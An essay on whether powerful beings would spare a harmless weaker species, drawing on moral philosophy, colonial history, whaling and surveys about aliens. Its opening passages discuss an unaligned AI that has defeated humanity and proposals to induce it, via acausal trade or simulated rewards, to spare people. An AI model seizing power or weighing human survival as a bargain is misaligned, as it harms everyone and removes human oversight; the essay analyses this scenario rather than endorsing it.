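Christiano thinks trade could work even between parties who never have any contact. In this "acausal trade", agents cooperate by predicting each other's decisions. For example, two exact copies of a person might sit in separate rooms, each choosing whether to keep one coin or have three coins sent to the other. Each copy can reason that the other will think the same way and make the same choice, so she will end up with three coins if she sends and one if she keeps.

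With people who are merely similar, sending is worthwhile only if choosing it raises the probability that the other person sends too by more than a third. That is a strong link to expect with an alien, but a smaller sacrifice requires a weaker one. If giving up a coin here could bring a trillion from elsewhere, a link of one in a trillion would be enough. Christiano accordingly says such arguments are quite strong when only small amounts of resources are at stake. In one form, evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose elsewhere in a very large universe. He thinks this could make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters greatly to any evolved civilisation. Soares replied that the idea had looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it closely, but he did not give his reasons there.

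Christiano also suggests that humans who kept control of the future could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward those that behaved kindly. An AI that really had won would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) makes this a specific offer. A simulated AI that left people alive and free on Earth would receive ten real planets to use almost as it liked, while one that did not could at best expect to keep running on a server.

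Let *w* be the chance that humans keep control, and *X* the total number of planets they would then pay. An AI that wants as many planets as possible gives up one by sparing Earth if it has truly won, so it gains on average when

wX > 1 − w

If *w* is 1%, humans would have to hand over at least 99 planets. They could easily do so if they owned even one galaxy, and Christiano thinks they would give up much more than a billionth of the universe to survive.

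Soares doubts that *w* is anywhere near 1%, in replies that Matolcsi quotes. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance may only be unsure about an outcome that is already settled, just as a person can give even odds on a coin that has already landed. The payment has to come from worlds where history truly went the other way. If that took 75 lucky events, each with even odds, *w* would be about one in 4 × 10²². To buy a single star, the survivors would have to pay nearly forty times the 10²¹ stars that Ord gives as the minimum for the whole reachable region. Matolcsi does not believe *w* is that low, and argues that one could start counting from 200 years ago, when there were more chances for history to turn out differently.

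Soares also thinks the survivors could not know what to offer, since the AI that won might have wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi avoids this by giving planets to the simulated AI and letting it choose what to do with them. Soares also doubts whether the survivors would want to give anything, because he guesses they could do more good by using everything in their own world. Matolcsi answers that only some of them would have to be willing, and that he intends to give from his own share.

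An AI might also have no reason to think that whoever ran a simulation would reward mercy rather than something else. Matolcsi replies that humanity's descendants would have at least as good a reason as anyone to simulate the moment when AI took over. Humans who found weak aliens could similarly guess that those most interested in simulating such a meeting might be the descendants of weak species that had survived one.

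Acausal trade could protect the weaker party only if the stronger one thought of it before acting. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay, who takes acausal trade seriously, still worries that AIs might not consider it until too late. Matolcsi's offer is stricter, since it requires the AI to commit to sparing people before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. Humans might be even slower to consider such a trade, since hardly anyone has heard of the idea. A government that met aliens tomorrow would be unlikely to spare them because of it.

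## The view that moral reasons bind any thinking being, and its critics

Fear, trade and law protect a weak species only while someone can make the strong suffer for killing it. Many philosophers think the strong also have a moral reason to spare it, which holds even if nobody could ever make them suffer. The Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a very similar case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), in which rational creatures live among humans but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist, however badly humans provoked them.

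Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to resist humans. He thought compassion would require people to treat them gently, but that people would not owe them justice. The creatures could own nothing, because they would have to give up any possession as soon as humans wanted it.

Hume used "justice" mainly to mean rules about property and promises, which he thought people follow because the rules are useful. Two farmers who leave each other's crops alone both do better than two who steal. Humans would gain nothing by extending such rules to creatures who could never fight back. He added that humans already stand in this position towards animals. He wrote that Europeans' advantage over the peoples of the Americas had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position towards them, and to abandon both justice and humanity.

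If Hume is right, the aliens can rely only on human kindness, unless they might one day be able to fight back. That possibility would give humans some reason to agree on rules with them now, but also a motive to attack early.

Hume opens the *Enquiry* by asking whether morals are the same for every rational being or rest on "the particular fabric and constitution of the human species". He suspected that reason and feeling both play a part, but that the final judgement depends on a feeling nature has given all humans. Someone who agrees with him can expect humans to be gentle without expecting the same of other minds.

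### Morality as a bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier defended a contractarian theory, in which moral rules are those that rational agents would agree to because each of them gains. He argued that agents do better if they are disposed to keep agreements with others who keep theirs, since they get chances to cooperate that cheats do not.

Gauthier's theory gives the aliens no more protection than Hume's does. Gauthier accepted that among unequals one side may gain most by coercing the other, and that his theory would then give it no reason to hold back. His rule that nobody should better their own position by worsening someone else's does not bind humans who expect to gain nothing by cooperating, because he defended it as a condition of fair cooperation.

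Many critics reject Gauthier's theory because it makes the wrong of killing someone disappear once the victim is helpless enough. Gauthier wanted to know which rules would bind an agent who felt no sympathy, though he did not deny that people feel it. His theory therefore applies to any mind that wants something, whatever its feelings, but it does not protect the weak. Hume relied on humane feelings to protect them, and other minds may lack those feelings. Immanuel Kant believed that reason alone could give every mind a duty to the weak.

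### Duties to any rational being

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argued that a moral law must hold for all rational beings, not only for humans. He reasoned roughly as follows. An agent that acts for a reason treats its aim as worth pursuing. Most aims are worth pursuing only because somebody has chosen them, so the agent must also value its own ability to choose. Every other rational being values itself for the same reason. The agent cannot consistently accept that reason in its own case and ignore it in theirs, so it must never treat them merely as a means to what it wants.

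Humans who accepted this view could not justify destroying the aliens to use their star's light, because the aliens could never agree to it. The aliens' strength and body shape would make no difference.

Critics usually attack the move from valuing oneself to valuing others. Two chess players each want to win, for the same reason, and neither contradicts herself by wanting the other to lose. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that reasons are not private in this way. She argued that someone who understands another person's plea to stop hurting them hears it as a reason to stop. That seems true of most people most of the time, but a spy can understand an enemy's orders without feeling any need to obey them, and a powerful alien might respond to human pleas in the same way.

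Peter Singer reaches a similar conclusion about species from a different starting point. He argues in *Practical Ethics* that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. If a human and an alien would suffer equally, their suffering counts equally. He considers killing more serious when the victim is a person, meaning a self-aware being that can see itself as existing over time. The aliens in the thought experiment have plans for their future, so they are persons in this sense and have the same claim to life as humans.

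Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), written in defence of animal research, applies this kind of reasoning to visitors far more advanced than humans. The Gorgons find human mathematics childish and are considering painful experiments on people. The article argues that if the Gorgons have no morality, asking what they ought to do is as pointless as asking what a lion ought to do. If they do have a morality, they would recognise humans as fellow moral agents and leave them alone. It adds that humans have already thought of a rule against interfering with less advanced civilisations, at least in science fiction, so wiser beings would almost certainly think of one too.

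The philosopher Robert C. Jones objected in the comments that moral agency may come in degrees, since children acquire it gradually, and that the Gorgons might then have far more of it than humans. The article's author replied that a quantity can have degrees and still have a limit, as temperature does at absolute zero. He saw no way to have more moral agency than someone who understands the rules and can control their own actions.

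Their disagreement matters greatly to a weaker species. If moral status stops rising once a creature can plan its life and follow rules, the aliens have the same status as humans. If it keeps rising with ability and an alien counts for a thousandth of a human, killing a billion aliens would be no worse than killing a million people. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes the bioethicist Julian Savulescu as accepting that, on one version of his view, cleverer people have more of a right to live.

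### Why separate minds might agree

Two species that had never met could both prove that there is no largest prime number, even if their brains had nothing in common, because they would be studying the same subject. If moral truths are like this, separately evolved minds might reach the same ones. Moral realists believe that moral truths hold regardless of what anyone thinks of them. In *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, an interview with Walker, Singer places Kant, Henry Sidgwick and Derek Parfit among those who believe in objective reasons for action, and Hume, John Mackie and A. J. Ayer among those who don't.

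Such agreement would not depend on common descent or similar evolutionary pressures, so it could extend to a mind that had never evolved, provided it could reason.

Four things have to be true before it protects a weak species. There must be moral truths that hold for every mind, they must forbid exterminating harmless species, the strong must discover them, and the strong must act on them. If each has an 80% chance of being true given those before it, the chance of all four is

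0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

and at 50% each it falls to about 6%. The numbers are invented, but some of the uncertainty in them is the same for every species. If moral truths do not exist, no species anywhere will discover them, however many species there are.

Even philosophers who believe in moral truths disagree about whether extermination is always wrong. Suppose that ten billion aliens live around a star that could support a hundred billion equally happy humans. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, might conclude that replacing the aliens would do more good. A Kantian would refuse to kill them, however many future humans could take their place. The utilitarian would also spare them if humans could settle an empty star just as easily, but the aliens' survival would then depend on such a star being available.

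### Whose side to take

If intelligent beings tend to discover moral truths, humans might meet aliens who understand morality better and judge humans harshly. In *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, an alien comes to Earth prepared to wipe people out. A reader of the physicist Sean Carroll's article *If Aliens Decided to Destroy Humanity, Could We Blame Them?* (2008) explained the reasoning in the film's remake, which is that planets with life are rare and humans are about to ruin one. The reader claimed only that this would justify the aliens if it were true.

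The philosopher Bernard Williams used a case like this to attack impartial morality. In *The Human Prejudice*, he argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans matter a great deal or very little, and that humans matter more to humans than other beings do. When people hear that humans are trapped in a burning building, they send help simply because the victims are human, without asking how self-aware they are.

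Singer calls such a preference speciesism and compares it to racism. Williams answers that racists made up claims about intelligence or character when they had to justify themselves, whereas people who favour humans rarely offer any further reason. He doubts that they could find one more basic than the preference itself. Anyone who thinks self-awareness matters but being human does not must explain why, and Williams suspects that the explanation would again assume that the universe itself favours some things over others.

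Williams then imagines several kinds of alien visitor. Some have faces that seethe with what look like worms, and want only to live rather closely with people. Others are good-looking and reasonable, with long experience of running peaceful societies. They would painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and of as much of their culture as peace required. In his most extreme case, benevolent and fair-minded aliens who understand humans well conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until the aliens remove humanity. Williams thinks the only question left then is whose side you are on.

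He expects utilitarians to collaborate with the aliens and other people to resist out of loyalty to their species. He thinks humans already use this idea of loyalty all the time. They have never needed to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can respond by appealing to loyalty to its own species.

Singer replied in 2009, in a passage Grau quotes. He considers it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But if that were the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery, he would reject the tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Savulescu suggests instead that humans could resist out of self-interest, even if morality required them to give up their lives. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether impartial morality itself could justify resistance.

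Williams had another reason to distrust impartial concern. He thought that anyone who felt all the world's suffering as vividly as their own would find it unendurable, and would destroy the planet if they could, along with any others like it. Singer and Savulescu answer that an impartial observer would also feel the world's happiness, so only an extreme pessimist would expect the observer to choose destruction. Grau thinks the suffering might be too much for any sane person, even alongside the pleasures. If Singer and Savulescu are right, aliens with good lives would have little to fear from an impartial judge, but a species whose lives were mostly misery would be in more danger.

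### Whether loyalty could justify extermination

The people who resist in Williams's story are defending themselves, but a harmless species would give humans nothing to defend against. Most people would think well of a mother who rescued her own child from a fire before a stranger's, but not of one who killed the stranger's child to give her own a larger bedroom. Loyalty to humans could similarly justify saving humans first without justifying an attack on aliens who threaten nobody.

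Williams would probably agree. He thought extending sympathy to other animals was part of being humane. He also wrote that if intelligent aliens arrived, anyone who thought the only question was how humans should treat them would be seriously underestimating the problem.

But Williams makes it hard to explain what is wrong with a loyalist who goes further and wants the aliens' planet for humanity. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes on the essay, asks which group loyalties are acceptable and why partiality to humans should need no justification. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, points out that many of the categories people treat as morally important have varied between times and places. Williams warned of the lies and violence that often go with group loyalty. Since he allows no appeal to a viewpoint outside human life, his objection to the loyalist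 must rest on other things that humans value, such as compassion. The aliens would then depend on human kindness, as they did in Hume's account.

The appeal to loyalty would be stronger if humans were dying out and could survive only on the aliens' planet. Some people who would never kill for extra land might kill to save their species. But the aliens would have just as good a reason to fight for their own, and loyalty would give neither side a reason to spare the other. If humans were the weaker species, the same principle would support destroying them.

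Humans might also stop seeing the aliens as outsiders. Savulescu imagines people discovering that half the human population is made of silicon. He expects hardly anyone would mind, and concludes that species does not really matter to people. Grau replies that people would still think of their silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being is not biological. Aliens who had lived among humans for generations might gain the same acceptance, but strange aliens on a distant planet would find it much harder.

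### The morals of hive-bees

Charles Darwin gave a reason to doubt that separately evolved minds would agree about morality. He wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Worker bees are female, and when food runs short they drive out or kill the drones, many of which are their brothers. Darwin thought that intelligent bees would have a conscience, but that they would consider different acts right than humans do.

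Sidgwick replied in 1872 that a superior bee would surely look for a "milder solution" to its population problem. A bee that could reason might notice that its brothers suffered and wonder whether killing them was necessary. Darwin answered in his second edition that many human societies had controlled their numbers by killing baby girls, so he doubted that the bee's solution would be milder.

In a 1985 essay that asks whether rape is wrong on Andromeda, the philosopher Michael Ruse argued that natural selection gave humans moral feelings because those feelings helped them live together. Aliens might share some general rules, such as returning favours, because these would help almost any social species, but their more specific rules would depend on their biology. The following year, Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that an intelligent species might sincerely regard cannibalism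 or the killing of parents as moral.

These examples are mostly about how members of a species treat one another. A society of bees that killed their brothers could leave other species in peace, and a society with gentle family customs might kill every stranger it met. The examples still undermine the assumption that an alien who takes morality seriously will have a morality that protects humans.

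### Whether selection could track moral truth

Sharon Street turned the evolutionary point into an argument against moral realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She begins by claiming that selection has strongly influenced what humans value. Parents who felt bound to look after their children left more descendants than parents who did not. If humans had evolved more like lions, she suggests, men might often feel that they ought to kill other men's babies.

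A realist then has to say how these influences relate to moral truths. If they are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have given humans true values. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Careful reflection does not solve the problem, because people assess each value using others that selection has also shaped.

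The realist might say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. Street replies that there is a simpler biological explanation. The feeling that they ought to care for their children leads people to do so, and they leave more descendants as a result, whether or not the feeling is true. She concludes that moral truths, if there are any, depend on what creatures already value.

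If Street is right, moral agreement between humans and aliens might be very weak evidence of moral truth. Both might believe in returning favours only because natural selection favoured it in each species. Agreement would be better evidence if it concerned something that selection would not have favoured in either.

The realists Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend Sidgwick's principle of universal benevolence, which holds that one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's. They argue that selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but would hardly have favoured caring equally about strangers. On their account, ancestors who could reason were better at finding food and outwitting rivals, and their descendants used the same ability to discover higher mathematics, which had never helped anyone survive. People might have discovered universal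 benevolence in the same way. Singer and de Lazari-Radek return to this argument in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), where they ask whether evolution casts more doubt on egoism than on benevolence.

The philosopher Guy Kahane objected in 2014 that the reply undermines itself. Universal benevolence requires people to promote everyone's good but doesn't specify what is good. An alien could accept that everyone's good counts equally and believe that the good consists of paperclips. Singer and de Lazari-Radek think that suffering is bad, but natural selection can explain that belief at least as easily as it explains family loyalty. If an evolutionary explanation discredits loyalty, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad.

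David Enoch offered another defence of realism in 2010, proposing that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, selection leads creatures towards a moral truth by pushing them to value survival, and they don't have to perceive that truth. Critics object that he assumes one of the moral truths in dispute. His proposal would also give a weak species little protection, because selection pushes creatures mainly to value their own survival and that of their relatives.

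The comparison with mathematics strengthens the realists' case, since natural selection clearly did not limit human thought to what helped people survive. But mathematicians can settle a dispute with a proof, and moral philosophers have no comparable method. Everyone who has agreed with Sidgwick so far has also been human, so their agreement may reflect a shared human psychology. Realists would have much better evidence if aliens that evolved to be fierce and solitary had independently arrived at universal benevolence.

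### Failing to see and failing to care

Even if the realists are right and exterminating a harmless species is wrong for everyone, a powerful mind might still do it, either because it did not see that it was wrong or because it saw this and did not care.

A mind could fail to see that killing persons is wrong because its evolution gave it misleading moral feelings, or because it never thought about the question. It might also agree that this is wrong but not realise that humans are persons. The weaker side could sometimes correct these mistakes by explaining itself, and the stronger side's greater intelligence would probably help it understand.

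Explanations would not help against a mind that understood everything and did not care. Hume's *Enquiry* holds that truths which arouse neither desire nor aversion "can have no influence on conduct and behaviour". His earlier *Treatise* calls reason "perfectly inert". *Hume's Ethics* (2023) warns against reading this as scepticism about morality, since Hume gave reason a large part in forming moral judgements. But he thought the motive had to come from feeling. Under the orthogonality thesis, too, a mind could be brilliant and still indifferent.

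Williams went further and denied that an indifferent mind has any reason to show mercy. He held that someone has a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by sound reasoning from what already motivates them. Savulescu objects that parents who did not care about their children would then have no reason to care. Grau answers that Williams counted loyalties, emotional habits and personal projects among a person's motives, and gave imagination a significant role in reasoning from them, so such parents might well have a reason they had not yet recognised. On Williams's view, an alien with none of the relevant motives would still have no reason to show mercy.

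Savulescu would say that this alien had a reason and ignored it. Both philosophers would expect the alien to attack, so knowing which of them was right would not help the humans facing it.

Kant thought that reason can motivate action, because recognising the moral law produces respect for it, which can move people to act against their desires. A study of psychopathic offenders by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) suggests that even humans can recognise that something is wrong without being moved to avoid it. The offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, although many of them had done terrible things. A Kantian could answer that they had only learned what other people call wrong, without grasping why it is wrong. But then a mind could be brilliant at everything else and still fail to grasp morality, so this answer explains indifference to morality without making it any less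 likely.

Some people want to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. When they discover that a familiar practice is wrong, they can feel bound to give it up even if they had felt no sympathy for its victims. Learning moral truths could lead humans or aliens with this motive to spare the other species. Selection or upbringing would still have to produce the motive, so this protection, like kindness, depends on what a species happens to want. But even a very weak wish to do right could be enough to spare one inhabited star, once the species knew that taking it was wrong.

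## What humans have done and what they say they would do

Nobody has met an alien, so the prediction that humans would spare one rests on how people have treated those at their mercy and on what people say they would do. The closest precedents are the treatment of peoples who could not or would not defend themselves against better-armed newcomers, and of animals with large brains.

### Invaded islands

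The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, south-east of New Zealand, closely resembled the non-hostile species in the thought experiment. Davis and Solomon write in the online encyclopedia Te Ara that in 1835 the Moriori still obeyed a ban on war that a chief named Nunuku had made 24 generations earlier. That year, about 900 people from two Māori tribes arrived by ship, weak from an overcrowded voyage, and the Moriori nursed them back to health.

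The newcomers soon made clear that they meant to take the islands. A thousand Moriori men met to decide what to do. The younger ones wanted to fight, since they outnumbered the invaders two to one, but the elders replied that Nunuku's Law was a covenant with their gods. The invaders killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the others. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* estimates that between a sixth and a fifth of the population died and describes the killing as the invaders' custom when they claimed land.

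Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863. About four-fifths of these deaths came after the first attack. Captors killed some Moriori, European diseases killed many, and others died of what the Moriori called *kongenge*, or despair. Only 101 Moriori were alive in 1862.

The two peoples shared Polynesian ancestors and spoke related languages, so the invaders could understand the people they were killing. The invaders may have feared the larger Moriori population at first, but no Moriori ever killed one of them. Players in the one-sided button game hardly ever attacked, but they had nothing to gain by attacking, whereas the invaders gained two islands and slaves.

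In 1863, a British magistrate freed the surviving Moriori, 23 years after Britain and Māori chiefs had signed the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1870, a court awarded 97.3% of the islands' land to one of the invading tribes, although almost all the invaders had gone home. It applied a rule that favoured whoever had occupied land in 1840, five years after the conquest. The law therefore upheld the invaders' claim to land they had taken by force, which counts against Hanson's hope that shared law will protect the weak from the strong.

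In Tasmania, the killers had more to fear, though they had created the danger themselves by taking Aboriginal land. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when British settlers arrived in 1803. As the settlers took more hunting grounds for sheep, Aboriginal groups raided their farms. In the war that followed, from the mid-1820s to the early 1830s, colonists killed between 600 and 900 Aboriginal people, by common estimates, and lost more than 200 of their own.

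Few colonists could speak any Tasmanian language. The fighting ended after George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher who had learned some of the local languages, persuaded most of the surviving Aboriginal people to leave with him. The government sent them to Flinders Island, where many died of disease. By 1847 only 47 were left at the settlement. Aboriginal Tasmanians survive today, many of them descended from women who had lived with sealers on other islands.

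The British government did not want this result. In 1830 the colonial secretary, Sir George Murray, warned that a policy of extinction would leave an "indelible stain" on Britain's character. But he was months away by ship, and the colonists who wanted the pasture had the guns. If a human colony found aliens on a planet it wanted, disapproval on Earth might protect the aliens just as little.

### An island left alone

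India treats the people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, very differently. They probably number between 50 and 200, and no outsider is known to speak their language. They have shot arrows at many people who came near. They killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018. The police arrested people who had helped Chau reach the island but did not pursue the islanders.

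A 1956 regulation restricts access to the island. Officials visited with gifts for several decades but stopped in the 1990s. They had good reason to worry about disease, because the neighbouring Great Andamanese had fallen from several thousand people to a few dozen after the British settled among them.

India gives up very little by leaving the island alone. The island covers about 60 square kilometres, one part in 55,000 of the country's area. That is still about 18 times Christiano's millionth, though a small forested island is worth less than an average piece of India. A completely indifferent government would have no reason to patrol the surrounding waters or to leave the islanders unpunished when they kill visitors. In this case, at least, people spare a group that is hostile to them, cannot explain itself and offers them nothing.

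### Whales

Whales pose little danger to humans and cannot tell us what they want. Industrial whalers killed about 2.9 million of them in the twentieth century, according to Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2014). Branch and colleagues (2004) estimate that the Antarctic blue whale population fell from about 239,000 to about 360 by the early 1970s. The whalers wanted oil for margarine and soap, and also sold the meat.

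Whalers had no wish to exterminate whales, but the mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that extermination could be the most profitable choice. Suppose a whale population grows by 3% a year and money in the bank earns 6%. Even a sole owner of the whales, with no need to race other hunters, would earn more by killing them all and banking the proceeds than by catching only enough each year to offset the population's growth, provided the last few were still worth catching.

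In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. By then whales were scarce, other oils had replaced whale oil, and most of the countries that voted for the ban did no whaling. People had come to care about whales too, helped by a best-selling record of humpback songs, though supporters of the ban also argued that nobody knew how many whales were left. The vote shows that people will protect another species when they give up almost nothing by doing so, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do while they still wanted the oil.

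The Soviet Union killed whales even when it gained very little. Its fleets killed nearly 49,000 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere after the Second World War but reported fewer than 3,000. The journalist Charles Homans described in 2013 how the fleets tried to meet production targets set by weight, although the country had little use for much of what they caught. This is a problem for Christiano's view that people do not kill for arbitrarily small gains. But the crews earned bonuses for meeting the targets, so an institution can give its members a reason to kill even when their society has almost none.

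### Neanderthals

Modern humans may have exterminated the Neanderthals, the only other people with comparable minds that they lived beside in Europe. Higham and colleagues (2014) date the Neanderthals' disappearance to about 40,000 years ago, after the two groups had overlapped in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years. The timing makes people suspect modern humans, but there is hardly any direct evidence of killing. The best-known example is a Neanderthal rib from Shanidar Cave in Iraq, with a cut that a modern human's spear may have made.

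The Neanderthals' extinction has other possible causes. Vaesen and colleagues (2019) modelled small Neanderthal populations and found that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and chance variation in births and deaths could have wiped them out without competition from modern humans. Climate and disease may also have contributed. The two groups had children together, and most people outside Africa inherited about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

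Modern humans could also have caused the Neanderthals' extinction without noticing, because the decline within any one lifetime could have been slight. A population of 10,000 that lost 4.5% of its members in each generation of 25 years would shrink to a single person in about 5,000 years. Modern humans may have exterminated the Neanderthals by taking the resources they lived on, but the evidence is too thin to tell whether they did.

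| Weaker side | What the stronger side could gain | What it feared | Whether they could talk | What stopped the killing or prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moriori | Land and slaves | Little, once nobody fought back | Yes | Colonial rule, after 28 years |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Sheep pasture | Raids on farms | Barely | Surrender and removal of the survivors |
| North Sentinelese | A small island | Arrows at close range | No | Indian law |
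| Whales | Oil and meat | Nothing | No | Scarcity, substitutes and a ban |
| Neanderthals | Perhaps hunting grounds | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, if there was any killing |

These outcomes seem to have depended more on what the strong could gain than on whether they could talk to the weak. The Moriori could talk to their invaders, while the North Sentinelese cannot talk to the Indian government. But five cases are very few, and none closely matches the thought experiment. The human victims should have been easier to sympathise with than aliens, which makes their fate discouraging. On the other hand, the settlers and invaders wanted land they could not easily find elsewhere, whereas humans who could cross interstellar space would have many empty planets to choose from.

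### Checking the millionth

Christiano's millionth, or about 100 million dollars a year, can be compared with what people now spend on protecting animals and nature.

| Spending | Dollars a year | Millionths of world output |
|---|---|---|
| All spending on biodiversity, 2019 | 124–143 billion | 1,240–1,430 |
| Gifts to American environmental and animal charities, 2023 | about 21 billion | 210 |
| Spending by conservation charities and foundations, 2019 | 1.7–3.5 billion | 17–35 |
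| Campaigns for farmed animals | roughly 200–300 million | 2–3 |

The 2019 figures are from the Paulson Institute's *Financing Nature* (2020), and the American figure is from the yearly report *Giving USA*. The last row is a rough estimate that people in the field often give.

The largest figure is the least useful as evidence of concern for animals, because governments protect forests and rivers partly to give people clean water and places to walk. Gifts to charity are better evidence, though many go to pets and zoos, which donors enjoy. Conservationists also mostly try to save species rather than individual animals, and sometimes poison thousands of rats to protect a rare bird. Poisoning the rats is not kindness in Christiano's sense, because they do not get what they want.

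Campaigns for farmed animals come closest to his definition because the donors seldom get anything in return. This spending, at two or three millionths, just passes his test.

But people also kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens. Campaigners therefore have about a third of a cent to spend on each of these animals. Fishing kills far more, 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year by one estimate (Mood and Brooke, 2024).

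As with cows, people gain something by the killing, so a better test of Christiano's claim is a case where they gain very little. Egg producers kill about seven billion newly hatched male chicks a year, because males do not lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Machines can now identify the males before they hatch, which adds roughly a cent to the price of an egg. A hen lays about 300 eggs a year, so sparing one chick this way takes about three dollars, and sparing all of them would take

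7 billion × 3 dollars = 21 billion dollars

or 210 millionths of world output. Germany and France have restricted the killing, but most countries have not. So even this apparently trivial sacrifice is far larger than the one Christiano relies on, and refusing to make it does not prove him wrong.

These figures suggest that he is right about a millionth, but that this is a very low standard, because people can meet it while causing enormous suffering to the same animals. Meeting it should reassure aliens only if they have nothing humans want.

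### Driving a species extinct on purpose

People rarely have to decide whether a species should continue to exist, but genetic engineering has made this a practical question. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins et al., 2025) considers three cases and concludes that deliberate extinction might occasionally be acceptable, "but only extremely rarely". Its 19 authors include ethicists, biologists and social scientists.

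The strongest candidate for eradication is the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living mammals. Governments have removed it from North America by releasing huge numbers of sterilised flies, whose mates produce no young. Genetic engineering could make this cheap enough to use across South America. One method makes females die unless they receive an antibiotic, so breeders can withhold it and release only males. Another is a gene drive, which passes a chosen trait to nearly all of an animal's descendants. Most of the authors find the argument for complete eradication compelling, because the fly causes terrible suffering and does not seem to be ecologically vital.

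They are more cautious about eradicating the mosquitoes that spread malaria, although the disease kills more than half a million people a year. Ending malaria only requires eliminating the parasite that causes it, and bed nets, vaccines and perhaps a genetic change to the mosquitoes could do that without wiping out the mosquitoes.

The remaining case concerns rats and mice that eat endangered birds on islands. A gene drive could remove them more humanely than poison, but a few animals might escape and spread it worldwide. The authors say that neither they nor any other commentators would accept more than a negligible risk of this, so even people who want to eradicate rats from islands do not want the species to go extinct.

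If experts reason this carefully about flies and rats, we might expect them to be much more careful about aliens who make plans. None of the arguments for eradicating the screwworm would apply to a species that harms nobody. The Hastings Center's *The existential possibilities for genome modification of species* also says that the case for eradication does little to justify an aggressive "God Squad", the nickname of the American committee that can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act.

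However, the experts were discussing the value of a species, and a species can survive even if nearly all its members are killed. Someone who cared only about preserving the alien species could take their planet and keep a few hundred of them in a reserve. Kaebnick and colleagues also suspect that dislike of parasites, or a sense that insects rank below other animals, may influence people's willingness to eradicate them. Humans might judge aliens that looked like maggots the same way. The experts also spend their careers thinking about such questions, so they may be much more reluctant to eradicate a species than the average voter or ship's captain.

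### What people say about aliens

Psychologists have asked ordinary people about aliens, mostly to find out why humans value animals less than one another. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with 2,217 Americans recruited online, about 1,900 of whom passed the checks for attention and understanding. Three of the studies used imaginary extraterrestrials, mainly a species called Atlans.

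In one of these, 559 people had to choose whether to help a human or a non-human. The researchers told some that typical Atlans had language, culture and politics, and others that typical Atlans had much simpler minds. A third group chose between humans and monkeys.

| The human's rival for help | Chose the human | Would flip a coin | Chose the non-human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlan from an intelligent species | 55.1% | 36.4% | 8.6% |
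| Atlan from a simpler species | 60.2% | 32.0% | 7.7% |
| Monkey | 85.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% |

On average, people strongly preferred the human over monkeys (1.51 standard deviations from neutral), but their preference for the human over intelligent Atlans was much weaker (0.65). When the human had a severe mental disability and the Atlan had an advanced mind, people were neutral on average. Whether the Atlan's species was typically intelligent made no clear difference.

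In another of the studies, 214 people judged what a rescuer ought to do. About 56% thought a human should save a human before an Atlan, and 40% thought an Atlan should save an Atlan before a human. Many people therefore allow aliens the kind of loyalty to their own species that Williams defended for humans. When a human had to choose between members of two alien species, 95% of people said to flip a coin.

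In the most relevant of the studies, 249 people answered questions about harm as well as help. If the only way to help a human was to actively harm an Atlan, 35.1% were willing to do it, compared with 57% for a monkey. Yet people rated the typical Atlan's mind as only slightly better than the typical monkey's, a difference that could easily be chance. This result fits the specific bias against animals that Caviola and colleagues had predicted. It suggests that people would be less willing to harm aliens than animals with similar minds, provided they do not come to think of the aliens as animals.

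Only about 60 people answered the question about harming an Atlan, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 47%. In that question, harming the Atlan would also help a human. Fewer people would presumably agree to harm an alien for a little extra starlight, but the study did not cover that case or the killing of a whole species.

In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues asked 652 English-speaking adults which of two groups of aliens they would save from a fire. One group always had ten aliens. If a participant saved that group, the next participant saw one more alien in the other group. Otherwise, the next participant saw one fewer. After many participants, the size of the other group settled around the number at which people valued the two groups equally.

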